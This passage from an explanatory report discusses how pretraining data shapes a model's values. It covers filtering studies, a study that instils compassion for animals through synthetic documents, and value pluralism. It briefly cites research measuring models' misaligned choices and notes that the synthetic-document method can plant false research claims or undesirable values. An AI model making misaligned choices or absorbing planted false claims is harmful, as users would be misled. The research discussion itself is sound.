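Filtering needs no new text, but it removes useful material along with the bad. Tice and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove discussion of AI from the pre-training data. The filter flagged 9.3% of the data, and it reduced misaligned choices much less than adding good examples did.

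Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models may not need quality filters. They compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The filters behind RefinedWeb kept 13% of the sample, and those behind DCLM kept 2.1%. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the whole sample if they trained for long enough. With enough training, sufficiently large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, while the smallest model did worse with them.

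Mohri and colleagues judged the models mainly by how well they predicted clean and educational text, so the result supports using a broad corpus to improve ability, but it does not establish that such a corpus gives a model better or more representative values. Developers will also have reason to keep filtering for some time. The researchers estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens in one large Common Crawl collection could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a million times the number used to pre-train the largest Olmo 3 model. If developers did stop filtering, they would recover much of the minority writing that filters remove, along with the spam and abuse.

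### Adding compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, deliberately taught a model a value that many people do not share. Most people oppose cruelty to animals, but the researchers' test also rewards a model for not suggesting that some animals deserve less care because of their species or how people usually use them. Many people who eat pork and keep a dog would fail that part. The researchers chose animals partly because ordinary training data contains little about the subject, which makes the effect of new text easier to see.

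Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 2,500 documents in the style of reports and policy papers. They presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions practise, but never told the reader to care about animals. They also linked AI systems' helpfulness and honesty with empathy for non-human beings. The template credited supporting findings to institutions picked at random from a list, and the researchers found such appeals to authority especially effective. A developer who uses this method may therefore teach a model false claims about research along with the intended value.

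Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.8% on the test after training on the documents and 40.4% after training on questions with compassionate answers. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so their format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning.

The documents also affected values they did not mention. In a separate comparison, models trained on them showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further fine-tuning. The score also depended on which model wrote the documents. It was 46.7% with documents from Gemini, and 37.3% and 38.4% with documents that Grok and Claude models wrote from the same template. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the Gemini model also graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own style.

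People who want a corpus to match society could object that this training deliberately moves a model away from public opinion. Those who want it to be better than society could reply that the public once accepted slavery. A pluralist would probably want the model to explain both a vegan's view and a farmer's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that the same technique can instil undesirable values. They call on developers to disclose such changes to training text and involve many parties in choosing which values to add.

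### Which disagreements are about facts

Better experiments could settle part of this dispute. Grieve and colleagues expect a balanced corpus to bring a model closer to a society's general values. Researchers could test this by training models on differently balanced corpora. If post-training erased the effect, developers would have little reason to collect new text to improve a model's values, though they might still want it to improve the model's knowledge. Experiments could also show whether the 4chan result holds for large models and for subjects other than toxicity, and how many times a model can be trained on a small community's writing before it stops learning from it.

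Other disagreements would remain even if researchers knew how every page affects every answer. They could then build a model that gives the Malawian daughter the advice most Malawians would give, or one that gives the advice a committee of ethicists prefers. Two people could agree on what each model would do and still disagree about which to build, or about who should sit on the committee.

The argument over animals includes disagreements about both facts and values. Whether fish feel pain is a question of fact, so evidence could change a model's answer and a reader's mind. People who agree about the pain can still disagree about how much it should count against a fishing village's income.
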